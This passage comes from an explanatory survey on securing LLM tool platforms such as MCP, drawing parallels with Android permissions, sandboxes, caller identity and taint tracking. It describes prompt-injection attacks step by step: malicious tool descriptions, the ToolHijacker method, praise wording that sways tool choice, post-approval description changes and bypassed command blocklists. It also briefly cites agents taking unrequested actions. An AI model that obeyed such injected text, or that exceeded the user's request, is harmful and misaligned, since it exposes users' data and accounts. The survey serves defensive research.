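If the notes tool runs as a local MCP server, its code can usually also read the user's photos, saved browser logins and keys for logging in to other computers. Many platforms ask the user to approve tool calls, but *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that approving a call doesn't limit which files the server opens.

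In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 MCP servers for functions that reach sensitive resources. They found network functions in 1,438 servers, functions for controlling the system (such as starting other programs) in 1,237, and file functions in 613. These counts don't distinguish access a server needs from access it doesn't. A weather tool, for instance, has to contact the network.

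Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring unnecessary access. They catalogued 21,097 servers and used an LLM to classify 4,806 of them by purpose and by whether they could access files. Of these, 787 (16.4%) had some file access even though their main purpose wasn't working with files. This is still a rough signal, because a tool may have a good reason to access files, such as saving its settings.

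The team then tested whether an attacker who influenced a tool's input could make it reveal a file it had no reason to open. They planted fake credentials outside the area each tool seemed to need, and ran three checks:

1. Without a sandbox, a harmful request had to succeed, usually by returning the fake credentials.
2. With a sandbox, an ordinary request had to work.
3. With the same sandbox, the harmful request had to fail.

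The team confirmed 150 cases that passed all three checks. A case counted only if the sandbox contained it, so the total can't be used as a success rate. In each case, the team could remove dangerous access without breaking the ordinary request they tried. An LLM had drafted the limits for each tool, and the team didn't measure how accurate those limits were.

A server can also have too much power over an online account. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, and most platforms give users no easy way to select a safe subset. Nearly all platforms also accept new tools automatically. If an update adds a tool for deleting code repositories, the model can use it without the user's approval. On Android, an app that adds a dangerous permission in an update still has to ask the user for it. A sandbox on the user's computer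 doesn't stop the deletion, because it happens on GitHub's machines and the server already needs access to GitHub for its normal work.

### A manifest for each server

AgentBound is the most direct attempt to apply Android's permission model to MCP servers. Bühler and colleagues started with 16 uses of AI agents described in research papers, such as tutoring and route planning. They broke each use into technical actions and matched the actions to the closest Android permissions.

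Most MCP servers run on desktops, so the team then compared the list with macOS's permissions. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location into one. They also added permissions that matter on a desktop, such as reading environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords for online services. The final list has 18 permissions, covering files, the system, networks, devices such as cameras, and a few others such as the clipboard.

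An AgentBound manifest contains a short description of the server and the permissions it needs. It might list reading and writing files without naming any particular file. The details come when the server starts:

1. The platform reads the manifest and asks the user to make each permission specific, for example by choosing a folder and whether the server can change its contents. If the platform requests something the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the launch.
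2. AgentBound creates a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the computer's files and network. Only the approved folders appear inside it.
3. AgentBound passes in the approved environment variables and no others.
4. It looks up the network addresses of the approved websites and sets a firewall to block all other traffic.
5. The server runs inside the container, and its developer doesn't have to change its code.

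AgentBound can restrict a weather tool's network access to its forecasting service, which is stricter than Android, where the internet permission covers every address. But AgentBound can't control what the service does with the location it receives.

The sandbox has detailed controls for files, environment variables and the network, which servers need most often. Other permissions are less developed. For a camera or microphone, a container can only allow or refuse access to the whole device, and finer control would require a separate trusted program on the computer.

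### Writing manifests for existing servers

Existing MCP servers don't come with these manifests, so the team built an LLM-based generator to write them. One model reads a server's code and documentation and produces five drafts, and a second model combines them into a final version. The team ran the generator on 296 of the most popular servers.

The manifests listed outgoing network access for 83.1% of servers, reading environment variables for 79.6%, reading files for 74.1% and writing files for 49.3%. The figure for reading files is much higher than expected from Li and colleagues' count, perhaps because the two teams used different servers and methods. Even so, about half the servers could run without permission to change the user's files.

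The team sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review and got no reply about 71 of them. Developers accepted 17 as correct, rejected four and were still discussing another four. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21 verdicts, from developers who were willing to respond. None of them reported a missing permission. One objected that a server didn't need to read files because it only contacted online services, and another wanted access limited to named environment variables. AgentBound applies this limit when the server starts.

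Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched these exactly for 28 servers and agreed on about 96% of individual permissions overall. Most of the differences were permissions the generator left out. Omitting a permission is safer than granting an unnecessary one, but it can stop a server from working.

Android's own permission list was a poor fit for some servers. When the generator used it, a few manifests requested permissions such as reading text messages. These servers controlled a phone connected to the computer, and on the computer itself they needed permission to run commands.

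### Which attacks AgentBound blocked

The researchers first wrote a server that tried to steal a private login key. With no restrictions, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it anywhere, and in the full sandbox it couldn't read the key.

They then tested 14 servers from two public collections of attacks. One combined several kinds of attack, and AgentBound could block only some of them. The results for the other 13 were:

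| Type of attack | Servers tested | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or vulnerable server code | 6 | 4 |
| Harmful instructions in a tool description | 2 | 2 |
| A description that becomes harmful after the user has come to trust the tool | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt injection through other text | 3 | 1 |
| A description that makes the model misuse another server's tool | 1 | 0 |

Two of the blocked servers, one for maps and one for weather, secretly switched to an address chosen by the attacker, and the firewall refused the connection. AgentBound's sandbox also prevented damage from some attacks that steered the model. The model was still fooled, but the resulting action needed a file or address outside the server's permissions.

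The one attack in the last row came from a server that provided the time. Its description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. AgentBound couldn't block this because the payment tool was making a transfer as usual and only the recipient had changed. It also couldn't protect a messaging server whose code was vulnerable to SQL injection, since that server needed access to its database.

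Bühler and colleagues say AgentBound isn't meant to stop attacks that change only the model's reasoning or output. The totals in the table depend on which attacks the collections happened to contain, so they aren't an estimate of how often AgentBound would work in practice.

The manifests made the test easier too. The team wrote them by hand for ten of the servers and used manifests generated from the harmless originals for the other four. A malicious developer could write a manifest that requests everything the attack needs, and the user would have to notice, as with a phone app that asks for too many permissions.

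The sandbox slowed operations only slightly, adding an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each one on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine. Starting a server took up to about 0.4 seconds longer, but a platform usually starts each server once and keeps it running.

For the umbrella question, a user could limit the weather tool to the forecasting service, the notes tool to its own folder with no network access, and the mail tool to the mail server. Malicious code in the weather tool then couldn't read the notes, and malicious code in the notes tool couldn't upload them. But if the forecast contained an instruction to email the day's messages to a stranger and the model followed it, AgentBound wouldn't block the email, because the mail tool would contact only the mail server, as the user had allowed.

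### A separate model for each app

In AgentBound, one model still reads every tool's text. IsolateGPT tests whether the app sandbox can extend to the model. Each app gets its own process, memory and LLM instance, with a separate context. Wu and colleagues restrict each process with seccomp, the system-call filter that Android uses, and limit its network requests to the app's own domain.

Apps communicate through a trusted intermediary called the hub. If the user asks to email a file from a cloud drive, the system works like this:

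1. The hub's model reads the request. It chooses the email app and notes that the drive app may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email app with its own model instance. If the app needs information from earlier conversations, the user has to approve sharing it.
3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. It has no direct connection to the drive app, so the email app requests the function from the hub.
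4. The hub returns the required formats for the request and the reply. It identifies the drive app only by a temporary code, so the email app doesn't learn which app it is dealing with.
5. With the user's consent, the hub delivers the request to the drive app and later returns the reply. Ordinary code, with no LLM, handles these messages and drops any that are in the wrong format.

The separate contexts matter more here than the separate processes. A malicious app's description reaches only that app's model instance, so it can't directly influence how other instances use their tools. Fixed formats help because a date or a number leaves little room for a hidden instruction. But apps also need to exchange ordinary text, which can contain hidden instructions, and IsolateGPT relies on the user to check that text.

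The team compared IsolateGPT with a version they built without isolation. The dishonest ride-sharing app's attempt to inflate a competitor's fare worked without isolation but failed in IsolateGPT, which compared the fares in a model instance that hadn't read either app's instructions. In another test, a malicious email contained instructions for the model to send the attacker a private document from the user's drive and then delete the evidence. IsolateGPT stopped this because the email app couldn't get the document without the user's permission.

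Isolation also prevented a mistake that involved no attacker. A user gave a medical app details of a recent heart operation, then booked a flight through a travel app that asked for "personal" information. Without isolation, the model included the operation in the booking. IsolateGPT prompted the user before sharing anything, so the user could refuse but would then have to retype some details.

On a larger set of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded without isolation. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a request for the user's permission, which always included a warning. These attacks could succeed only if the user ignored the warning. The tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models would probably resist more of the attacks, but the user would still have to judge any that got through.

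Wu and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within a single app. In the umbrella question, if the forecast contains the malicious passage, the weather app's model instance has no mail tool to misuse, and the user would have to approve any request to the mail app. But if the passage arrives in an email, the mail app's model instance reads it and has access to both the messages and the function that sends them. Isolating the apps from each other would not prevent this attack, though the user might still stop it because IsolateGPT requires consent before an app takes an irreversible action such as sending an email.

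### What separate models cost

IsolateGPT gave correct answers as often as the version without isolation, including on tasks that needed several apps to work together. It was slower because the hub and each app have to plan separately. The extra time was under 30% for 75.73% of queries, but the slowest tenth took more than twice as long as without isolation.

The delay grew with the number of apps. Queries that used one app took an average of 39 seconds with isolation and 32 without, while those that used 10 to 13 apps took 127 seconds with isolation and 58 without. In a sample of queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Wu and colleagues started every app from scratch for each query, which a finished product could avoid, and models have since become faster and cheaper. Even so, many requests to an LLM platform involve several tools, and isolation adds the most work to those.

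### Sandboxes in shipped products

Companies have mostly chosen the simpler design of putting one sandbox around the agent's work instead of one around each tool and model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's computer. At first it asked for approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. InfoQ (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests, which made them a weak safeguard. Anthropic then added a sandbox, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

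The sandbox lets Claude Code's commands read and change files in the current project folder but stops them from changing files elsewhere. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits also apply to any program a command starts. A program outside the sandbox handles all network traffic, allowing connections only to approved domains and asking the user about new ones. This restriction matters because a command may still be able to read a file it can't change, and the network is the obvious way to send the contents to an attacker.

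Much of this protection comes from features that phones also use. On a Mac, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the kernel sandbox that also confines iOS apps. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the computer's files. Android relies more on user IDs and SELinux to restrict file access. Anthropic's documentation also describes an optional seccomp filter that blocks a type of connection between programs on the same computer.

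A phone separates apps from one another, while Claude Code's sandbox separates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer. Commands run in the same project can still affect one another's files. The sandbox also may not cover the agent's MCP servers, which, as Huang and colleagues note, run as separate processes.

Anthropic uses stronger isolation in two other products. Willison (2026) summarises the differences:

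- Claude.ai runs code in gVisor, which places an extra layer of software between a program and the kernel. The code runs on Anthropic's servers and can't reach the user's own files.
- Claude Cowork, which works with files on a desktop computer, runs in a virtual machine with its own operating system. A program that takes over that system's kernel still has to get past the virtual machine to reach the rest of the computer. Android's protected virtual machines apply the same idea.

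Even a strong sandbox can't protect a secret if someone puts it inside and lets the agent send it out. Anthropic therefore tries to keep login credentials outside the sandbox. It has put most of its agent security effort into this kind of containment, and says that many of its most surprising security failures were also in containment.

WebAssembly, a portable format for programs, can confine individual tools more tightly. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) uses it to check what a tool does before anyone adopts it. The tool gets one data folder and a few chosen environment variables, and by default the sandbox blocks or supervises its network use. Tools that can't run in WebAssembly have to run as normal programs, and the paper recommends putting untrusted ones in a container or a bubblewrap sandbox.

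Some developers instead give an agent a list of forbidden commands. Android's SELinux rules do the reverse, refusing anything not on an approved list. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

### Comparing the designs

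No sandbox can determine whether an agent is using a permission for the purpose the user intended. This can be a problem even without an attacker. Rashidi cites research in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and reports finding no access control work that addresses this.

Rashidi's review of 39 papers also found that researchers almost never test isolation and permission systems on the same benchmark. The following comparison is therefore based on what each design can control, not on measured success rates:

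| Attack | Sandbox and permissions for each tool (AgentBound) | Separate process and model for each app (IsolateGPT) | Sandbox around the agent's work (Claude Code, Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool code | Limits it to approved files, settings and addresses | Limits its system calls and network use | Limits it only if the tool runs inside the sandbox |
| Theft of local files | Blocks access to files the user hasn't approved | Blocks direct access; apps need permission to get one another's data | Limits where data can go; a virtual machine can also keep files out of reach |
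| Misuse of a granted right | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it, but asks before irreversible actions | Doesn't stop it |
| Text that steers the model | Stops only actions that exceed a tool's permissions | Makes it harder for one app's text to affect another app, but doesn't protect an app from text it reads itself | Stops only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary |

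## How does a platform know which tool it is calling?

A sandbox limits what a tool can do once the platform has called it, but it doesn't affect which tool the platform calls. Suppose the user with the umbrella question has installed two weather tools from different developers. Both offer forecasts, and the platform needs only one. Similarly, when several Android activities match an implicit intent, the user picks one.

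On an LLM platform, the model normally chooses a tool based on the name, description and expected arguments that the developers wrote. The tool then receives whatever the model sends it, which for a mail tool means the whole message.

### How wording changes the choice

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a developer could gain from wording alone. They took 258 requests that each needed one tool, then offered the model two copies of that tool with different descriptions. They ran each request twice, switching the order of the tools. Some of the results for GPT-4.1 were:

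| Addition to one copy's description | Edited copy used correctly | Original copy used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective function for the purpose, and the model should call it whenever possible | 78.3% | 10.5% |
| Its developers actively maintain it | 79.7% | 18.6% |
| Google developed it | 66.7% | 46.5% |
| Over 100,000 users trust it | 57.9% | 45.0% |
| An example of how to use it | 47.3% | 41.9% |

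The two rates can add up to more than 100% because the model sometimes called both copies. When several additions were combined, the edited copy was used over 11 times as much as the original. The effects of the additions varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, favoured the "most effective" tool about as strongly as GPT-4.1 did, but Google's name had no effect on its choices.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise could also lead a model to a tool that couldn't do the job. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools at a time. When the tools were equally suitable, four kinds of praise together raised the praised tool's share by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a forecast, helped only about as much as one superlative.

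Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the request, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%. In the worst case, the task involved a 300 MB file and the tool accepted only 5 MB. Nano chose that tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

Technical details such as argument names can also affect which tool a model chooses. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models from different companies on five tasks, with two, three or five tools to choose from. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the argument for the recipient's address. Renaming it from "to" to "recipient_id" cut that tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. The new name may have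 suggested an account number instead of an address, since renaming the argument to "receiver" left the tool with 35% to 51%. In public registries, the team found 169 tools named "send_email", with 78 different sets of arguments.

When two tools differed only in name, their position often determined which one a model picked. When the task was to place an order, all five models picked the first tool in at least 92% of trials. The bias can change direction even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first tool here, but in Wang's experiments it chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. By contrast, Android used to choose between matching services at random, which gave each an equal chance.

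These biases weakened when the request gave the model a reason to prefer one tool. If the user wanted to copy somebody in on an email and only one tool accepted a CC address, all five models chose that tool every time, wherever it was in the list. This helps users when tools are described honestly, but it helps less against an attacker, who can claim any feature in a description, just as a malicious Android app can list any action in its intent filters.

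Good descriptions are useful, so platforms can't simply ignore them. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that the model was up to 260% more likely to choose servers with accurate, complete and concise descriptions than equivalent servers. Blocking obvious boasts isn't enough, because *MPMA* (2025) describes subtler advertising that presents a tool as reliable and precise and also led the model to choose it. The effects of descriptions are also hard to predict. When *BiasBusters* (2025) swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in a group, the two tools' selection rates reversed in one group but changed only modestly in another.

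### One malicious tool among thousands

A platform with thousands of tools can't show the model every description. It first uses a retriever, a program that scores how closely each description matches the request, and gives the model only the best few. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolHijacker that gets a malicious tool through both steps:

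1. The attacker writes a few sample requests for the target task, such as questions about the weather.
2. An LLM turns these requests into the first half of the tool's description, so that the retriever gives it a high score for similar requests.
3. The attacker sets up a substitute model with some substitute tools, and has an LLM rewrite the second half of the description until the substitute model reliably picks the malicious tool.
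4. The attacker joins the two halves and publishes the tool.

The attacker doesn't need access to the real platform's model, retriever or list of tools. The team added a single malicious tool to one library of 199 tools and another of 9,650, and tested eight models. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96% of requests with the smaller library and 85% with the larger one.

The attack needed both halves of the malicious description. In a test on one task, the first half alone always got the tool onto the shortlist, but GPT-4o then chose it only 5% of the time, compared with 99% when the description had both halves. A filter that looked for unnatural text missed 86% of the malicious descriptions, because an LLM had written them in ordinary prose.

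The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at resisting injected instructions. But praise doesn't have to contain an instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions from tools may not make it sceptical of advertising. Wang and Li and colleagues found several models from 2026 easy to sway.

### When two things share a name

Even when the model has chosen the right tool, the platform still has to connect the name in the model's request to the right server. Experience with Android suggests that names alone are a weak basis for trust.

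Android developers can define custom permissions to control which other apps can use their components. *Resolving the Predicament of Android Custom Permissions* (Tuncay, Demetriou et al., 2018) reports that 65% of 1,308 popular apps did this. Most of the permissions were signature permissions, meant only for the developer's own apps. But any developer could define a permission with almost any name, and Android enforced permissions by name alone.

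Android wouldn't let two apps on one phone define the same permission, so the researchers' attack used two malicious apps at different times:

1. The user installs the first app. It defines a permission with the same name as the victim's, but classes it as "dangerous", so that the user can grant it.
2. The user installs the second app and grants it this permission.
3. The user removes the first app, or its developer removes the definition in an update.
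4. The user installs the victim's app, which defines the real permission. Android should now withdraw the earlier grant, but a bug leaves it in place.
5. The second app uses the victim's protected components.

The researchers used this flaw to read medical records in the health app CareZone and to start calls through Skype. Google acknowledged the flaw as severe. The team proposed that Android internally add the developer's signature to the name of each custom permission. They decided against adding the app's package name because a malicious copy of an app can use the same one.

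Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool called "search". MCP advises platforms to tell such tools apart, for example by adding a prefix that identifies the server. It also warns against relying on the name that a server reports for itself, since another server may report the same one. The platform therefore has to get the prefix from somewhere else, such as the web address it used to connect.

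Prefixes prevent accidental mix-ups, but they don't show which server to trust. Acharya and Gupta describe an attack called tool shadowing, in which a malicious server offers a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar description. Prefixes give the two tools different names, but the model still has to choose between them. A verified web link on a phone is stronger than a prefix because the website's owner has confirmed which app may open it.

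### Which program is calling?

A tool also needs to know who is calling it. On Android, Binder supplies the sender's ID, but a program that sends an MCP request identifies itself. In an example from Model Context Protocol, the only ID it gives is the name "my-app". A server that needs to verify the caller must ask for other evidence, such as an access token.

Many servers don't identify the program calling them, a problem that *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls caller identity confusion. Suppose an employee authorises a server once to access a company's Slack messages, and the server keeps the token for later. If another program then requests messages, and the server checks only that it has a token and not who is asking, it hands them over.

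The team built a program that traces the path from each incoming tool call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for a check on the caller. Where the code was unclear, they ran the server and tried the call. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) were insecure. The total is approximate because the program's analysis of these checks missed 8% to 10% of cases in the team's evaluation and had a false positive rate of just under 5%. An attacker also has to be able to reach the server, and the study didn't measure how many servers strangers could reach.

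The team looked at 87 widely used open-source MCP projects and found eight with similar authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

Each MCP developer has to write such checks from scratch, without a central list of permissions like Android's. Gorski found that Google's developers sometimes left out checks too. But they could at least get a reliable ID for the caller from the kernel.

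*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that MCP started without authentication and later adopted OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Many servers then let any program register itself, which created large numbers of anonymous clients. The paper also notes that agents often act under the user's own identity, so a service can't tell whether a person or a model made a request.

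The July 2026 version of MCP brought its authorisation closer to ordinary OAuth, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Huang and colleagues had proposed recording the caller's identity at the start of a session and checking it on each later call. The new version complicates this fix because it has no sessions at the protocol level, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server now has to check credentials with every request.

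Servers that keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can give the model a reference to pass back later. Under the specification, servers that authenticate callers should treat this reference as "a name, not a capability" and check each time that the caller may use it. Hardy preferred references that carried their own authority, but these references pass through the model's context, where text from another tool might cause the model to reveal them.

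### When a tool changes after approval

Android accepts an update to an app only if the developer signed it with the same key as the installed version. Someone who takes over the developer's website can't use it to replace the app on people's phones without also stealing the key. Until an update arrives, the phone keeps running the code it already has.

Because a remote tool has no installed copy, its developer can change the code between any two calls, and can also change the description that the model reads. Under the current MCP specification, a server's list of tools may change, and the server should notify platforms that have asked to hear about changes. A platform can keep a copy of the list for a period that the server sets (five minutes in the specification's example). The specification's rules for tools don't require developers to sign their descriptions, or platforms to get the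 user's approval again after a change.

A malicious developer can therefore offer a harmless tool, wait until people have approved it, and then add a prompt injection to its description. Acharya and Gupta describe two variations, in which the developer reverts the tool to an older version with a known vulnerability or expands its abilities so gradually that no single change looks serious. None of the three security benchmarks they compared fully tests for any of these attacks, so there is little evidence of how well platforms defend against them.

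### Pins, signatures and registries

A platform could pin each tool's description. When the user approves a tool, the platform stores a fingerprint of the description, a short value that changes if anyone edits the text. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it compares the new fingerprint with the stored one and blocks the tool if they differ. Harmless corrections also trigger the block, so somebody has to review every edit. Pinning doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, and it can't detect a change in the tool's remote code.

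Signatures would allow honest updates without a review each time. Acharya and Gupta list several proposals, including ETDI, which adds a cryptographic identity to each tool's definition, and MCPS, which signs messages. If platforms also required the same key for every update, as Android does, they could detect an attacker who took over the name of an abandoned package. But a developer can also sign a dishonest description. Android's signatures cover the code that the phone will run, whereas a signed description is not reliable evidence of what code runs on someone else's server.

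Registries, the public directories where people find tools, could make tools easier to compare. Wang suggests that they list capabilities and limits in separate fields, keep sales text away from the model and randomise the order of tools. In tests with numerical limits, nano chose a capable tool 88% of the time when it saw only such fields, up from 49%. Most of the benefit came from weakening the effect of praise, since nano already chose correctly 84% of the time when the ordinary description contained none. Labelling a tool "Sponsored" reduced the preference for sales-heavy descriptions by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, while a general warning about commercial partners affected only one.

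Someone would still have to check that the field values were true. Listing tools in random order can also keep platforms from reusing earlier processing, which they can do when the start of the context stays the same. This is partly why MCP advises each server to list its tools in a consistent order.

For sensitive jobs, a platform could let the user, not the model, choose the tool. The user could pick one mail tool in the settings, much as Android users pick a default browser, and the platform could leave all other mail tools out of the context so that exaggerated descriptions couldn't affect which one is used. This works only for jobs the user has thought of in advance, and many people connect tools so that the model can find one for a job they hadn't expected.

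## Can an agent lose privileges when it reads untrusted text?

A user can pick an honest mail tool and still receive mail from a dishonest stranger. Phone researchers had a rule for apps in a similar position. Under IPC Inspection, which Felt and colleagues proposed in 2011, an app that received a message kept only the permissions it shared with the sender. A platform could apply the same rule to an LLM agent each time new text enters its context:

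P(agent) becomes P(agent) ∩ P(source)

### An agent that runs out of rights

Suppose that an agent can read mail, send mail, edit notes and use the network. The user asks it to read today's mail, check the forecast and email a summary of both to a colleague. If the platform treats the tool that returned each result as its source, the agent's rights shrink like this:

| Event | Rights of the source | Rights left to the agent |
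|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | All four | 4: read mail, send mail, edit notes, network |
| The mail tool returns today's messages | Read mail, send mail, network | 3: read mail, send mail, network |
| The weather tool returns the forecast | Network | 1: network |
| The agent tries to email the summary | | Refused |

Checking the forecast first wouldn't help, because the agent would then lose the right to read the mail.

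The rule is also too permissive. After the first result, the agent can still send mail, even though one of the messages may contain an instruction to forward all the others. It keeps this right because the mail tool has it, although the people who wrote the messages don't. If the platform instead treats the author of the text as its source, a stranger's email has no rights, and the agent drops from four rights to none as soon as it opens the inbox.

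IPC Inspection avoided this problem on phones by exempting replies. The same exemption would leave an agent almost unprotected, because tool results are replies to the agent's requests and are a main route for prompt injection.

An older technique called history-based access control reduced a program's rights after it received a reply. It let a developer check the reply and then restore the lost rights so that the program kept working. Felt and colleagues rejected this because a careless developer could restore the rights every time an operation failed. Some designs for LLM agents have since returned to the idea, but they have the user decide whether to restore the rights.

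### Following data through a phone

Another approach is to label the data and follow it as programs use it, which is called taint tracking. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *TaintDroid*, built a version of Android that did this for private information:

1. An app asks for the phone's location. TaintDroid attaches a "location" label to the answer.
2. The app calculates with the location. When an instruction combines two values, the result gets the labels of both.
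3. If the app puts a labelled value into a file or a message to another app, the whole file or message gets the label.
4. When labelled data is about to leave over the network, TaintDroid records the label, the app and the destination.

TaintDroid kept records but didn't block anything. To test it, the team took 1,100 popular free apps and found 358 that could use the internet as well as the phone's location, camera or microphone. They picked 30 of these at random and used them by hand for about 100 minutes in total.

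TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections. The team judged 37 to be clearly legitimate, such as downloading a map of the user's surroundings. The other 68, from 20 of the 30 apps, were possible misuse. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, sometimes when no advert was on the screen. Seven sent the phone's unique hardware number. One app sent the phone number and SIM card details right after installation, before the user had opened it. All these apps had permission to read the data and to use the internet, so Android's checks allowed the transfers.

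Tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 14%, increased memory use by 4.4% and made messages between apps take 27% longer. The journal version of *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) reports a slowdown of up to 32% on a later version of Android that ran apps faster. The team also retested the 20 apps that still existed in 2012, and about two-thirds still handled private data suspiciously.

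TaintDroid tracked data only when a program copied it or calculated with it. Suppose an app looks at one bit of a secret, then sends the word "yes" if the bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0. Neither word has a label, so TaintDroid would miss the leak. To catch it, a system has to label everything a program does after a decision based on the secret. Felt and colleagues considered this kind of tracking as a defence against confused deputy attacks. They expected it to make programs more than ten times slower and to spread labels so widely that the system would refuse far too much.

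Labels could spread too far even in TaintDroid. It gave a single label to the whole IMSI, the number that identifies a mobile subscriber, which includes country and network codes. Android uses these codes as settings in many ordinary messages, so everything else in those messages got the label too, as did anything apps calculated from it. The team had to turn this label off for its tests.

### One label for the whole context

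TaintDroid could follow data through an app because each instruction has known inputs. A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so it is safest to give the output the labels of everything the model has read. The whole context then shares one set of labels, like one of those Android messages, and a single email is enough to label all of it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, worked out what this means for agents. Information-flow control means labelling data by origin or secrecy, and allowing or refusing actions according to the labels. The team, at Microsoft, used two labels:

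- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data. Only people who may read both of two documents may read something derived from both. If the sets are {Ana, Ben, Carl} and {Ben, Carl, Dina}, the result is {Ben, Carl}.

The second label shrinks by intersection, much as permissions did in IPC Inspection.

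Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the model requested it from a trusted context. The other allows a message to be sent only if all its recipients may read everything that went into it. The second policy alone doesn't stop prompt injection. An attacker could still get the agent to send a message, but only one containing information its recipients were already allowed to read.

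Even these policies let the data an agent reads have some influence on which tools it calls, so an observer who can see the calls may be able to infer something about that data. Full noninterference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues estimate that it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. They accept a weaker property that covers direct flows of data, as TaintDroid did.

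Phone researchers had made a similar concession. In *Modeling and Enhancing Android's Permission System*, Fragkaki, Bauer and colleagues (2012) wanted to prevent an app without a permission from affecting whether anyone used a component which that permission protected. They expected this rule to be too restrictive in practice, so their system, Sorbet, let developers write explicit exceptions.

It may also be possible to label a model's output more narrowly. Costa and colleagues describe another team's method, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages.

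### A planner that never reads the mail

If untrusted text restricts whatever model reads it, a different model can read it instead. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a privileged model that plans the work and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code carries values between them, and the privileged model refers to each value by a name, such as "email 1", without reading its contents.

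Google DeepMind turned this idea into a full system, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years with little progress towards a robust defence. As TechSpot explains, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a simplified version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

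In CaMeL, the umbrella question would go roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's question and the tool descriptions. It writes a program that fetches today's mail, has the quarantined model summarise it, fetches the forecast, has the quarantined model say whether it will rain, and shows the user both answers.
2. The interpreter fetches the mail and stores it. The privileged model doesn't see it.
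3. The quarantined model summarises the messages.
4. The interpreter fetches the forecast, which contains the passage asking for the day's messages to go to an outside address. The quarantined model reads the passage but has no mail tool to use.
5. The interpreter shows the user the two answers and stops.

The program has no line that sends mail, and the forecast can't add one. The attacker can still affect the answers. A malicious message might get the quarantined model to leave another message out of the summary, and a malicious forecast might lead the user to expect dry weather on a wet day.

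If the user had also asked the agent to email the summary to a colleague, the program would contain a line for sending it. The colleague's address would come from the user's request, so the forecast couldn't replace it. If the program had to take the address from one of the messages, the interpreter would have a record that it came from untrusted text, and could block the email or prompt the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends these checks in addition to a sandbox.

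The paper also criticises the choice of Python, because features such as error handling that jumps to another part of the program make it hard to prove where information can go. It recommends a smaller language with simple conditions and limits on how often a loop can repeat.

### When the instructions are in the email

CaMeL fixes the plan before any model reads the data. This works for an example in Willison's 2023 post, where a user asks an assistant to add the action items from Julia's latest email to a to-do list. The privileged model can write this plan in advance because the task needs one email and one list, whatever the email says.

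Suppose the user asks the assistant to read Julia's email and do what she wants. Julia may want a reply, a calendar entry or a flight. The privileged model can't write the program without the details of her request, and CaMeL doesn't let it read the email. It could write a branch for a foreseeable case, such as sending an email only if the forecast says rain, but not for an unforeseen request. The user wants Julia's text to control the agent, which CaMeL prevents.

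FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, can do some of these tasks. It hides a tool result only if adding it to the context would change the context's label. The planning model sees trusted results directly and gets a variable name in place of each untrusted one. If the user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar, it can work like this:

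1. The planning model calls the mail tool. FIDES stores the untrusted messages in a variable, so the context stays trusted.
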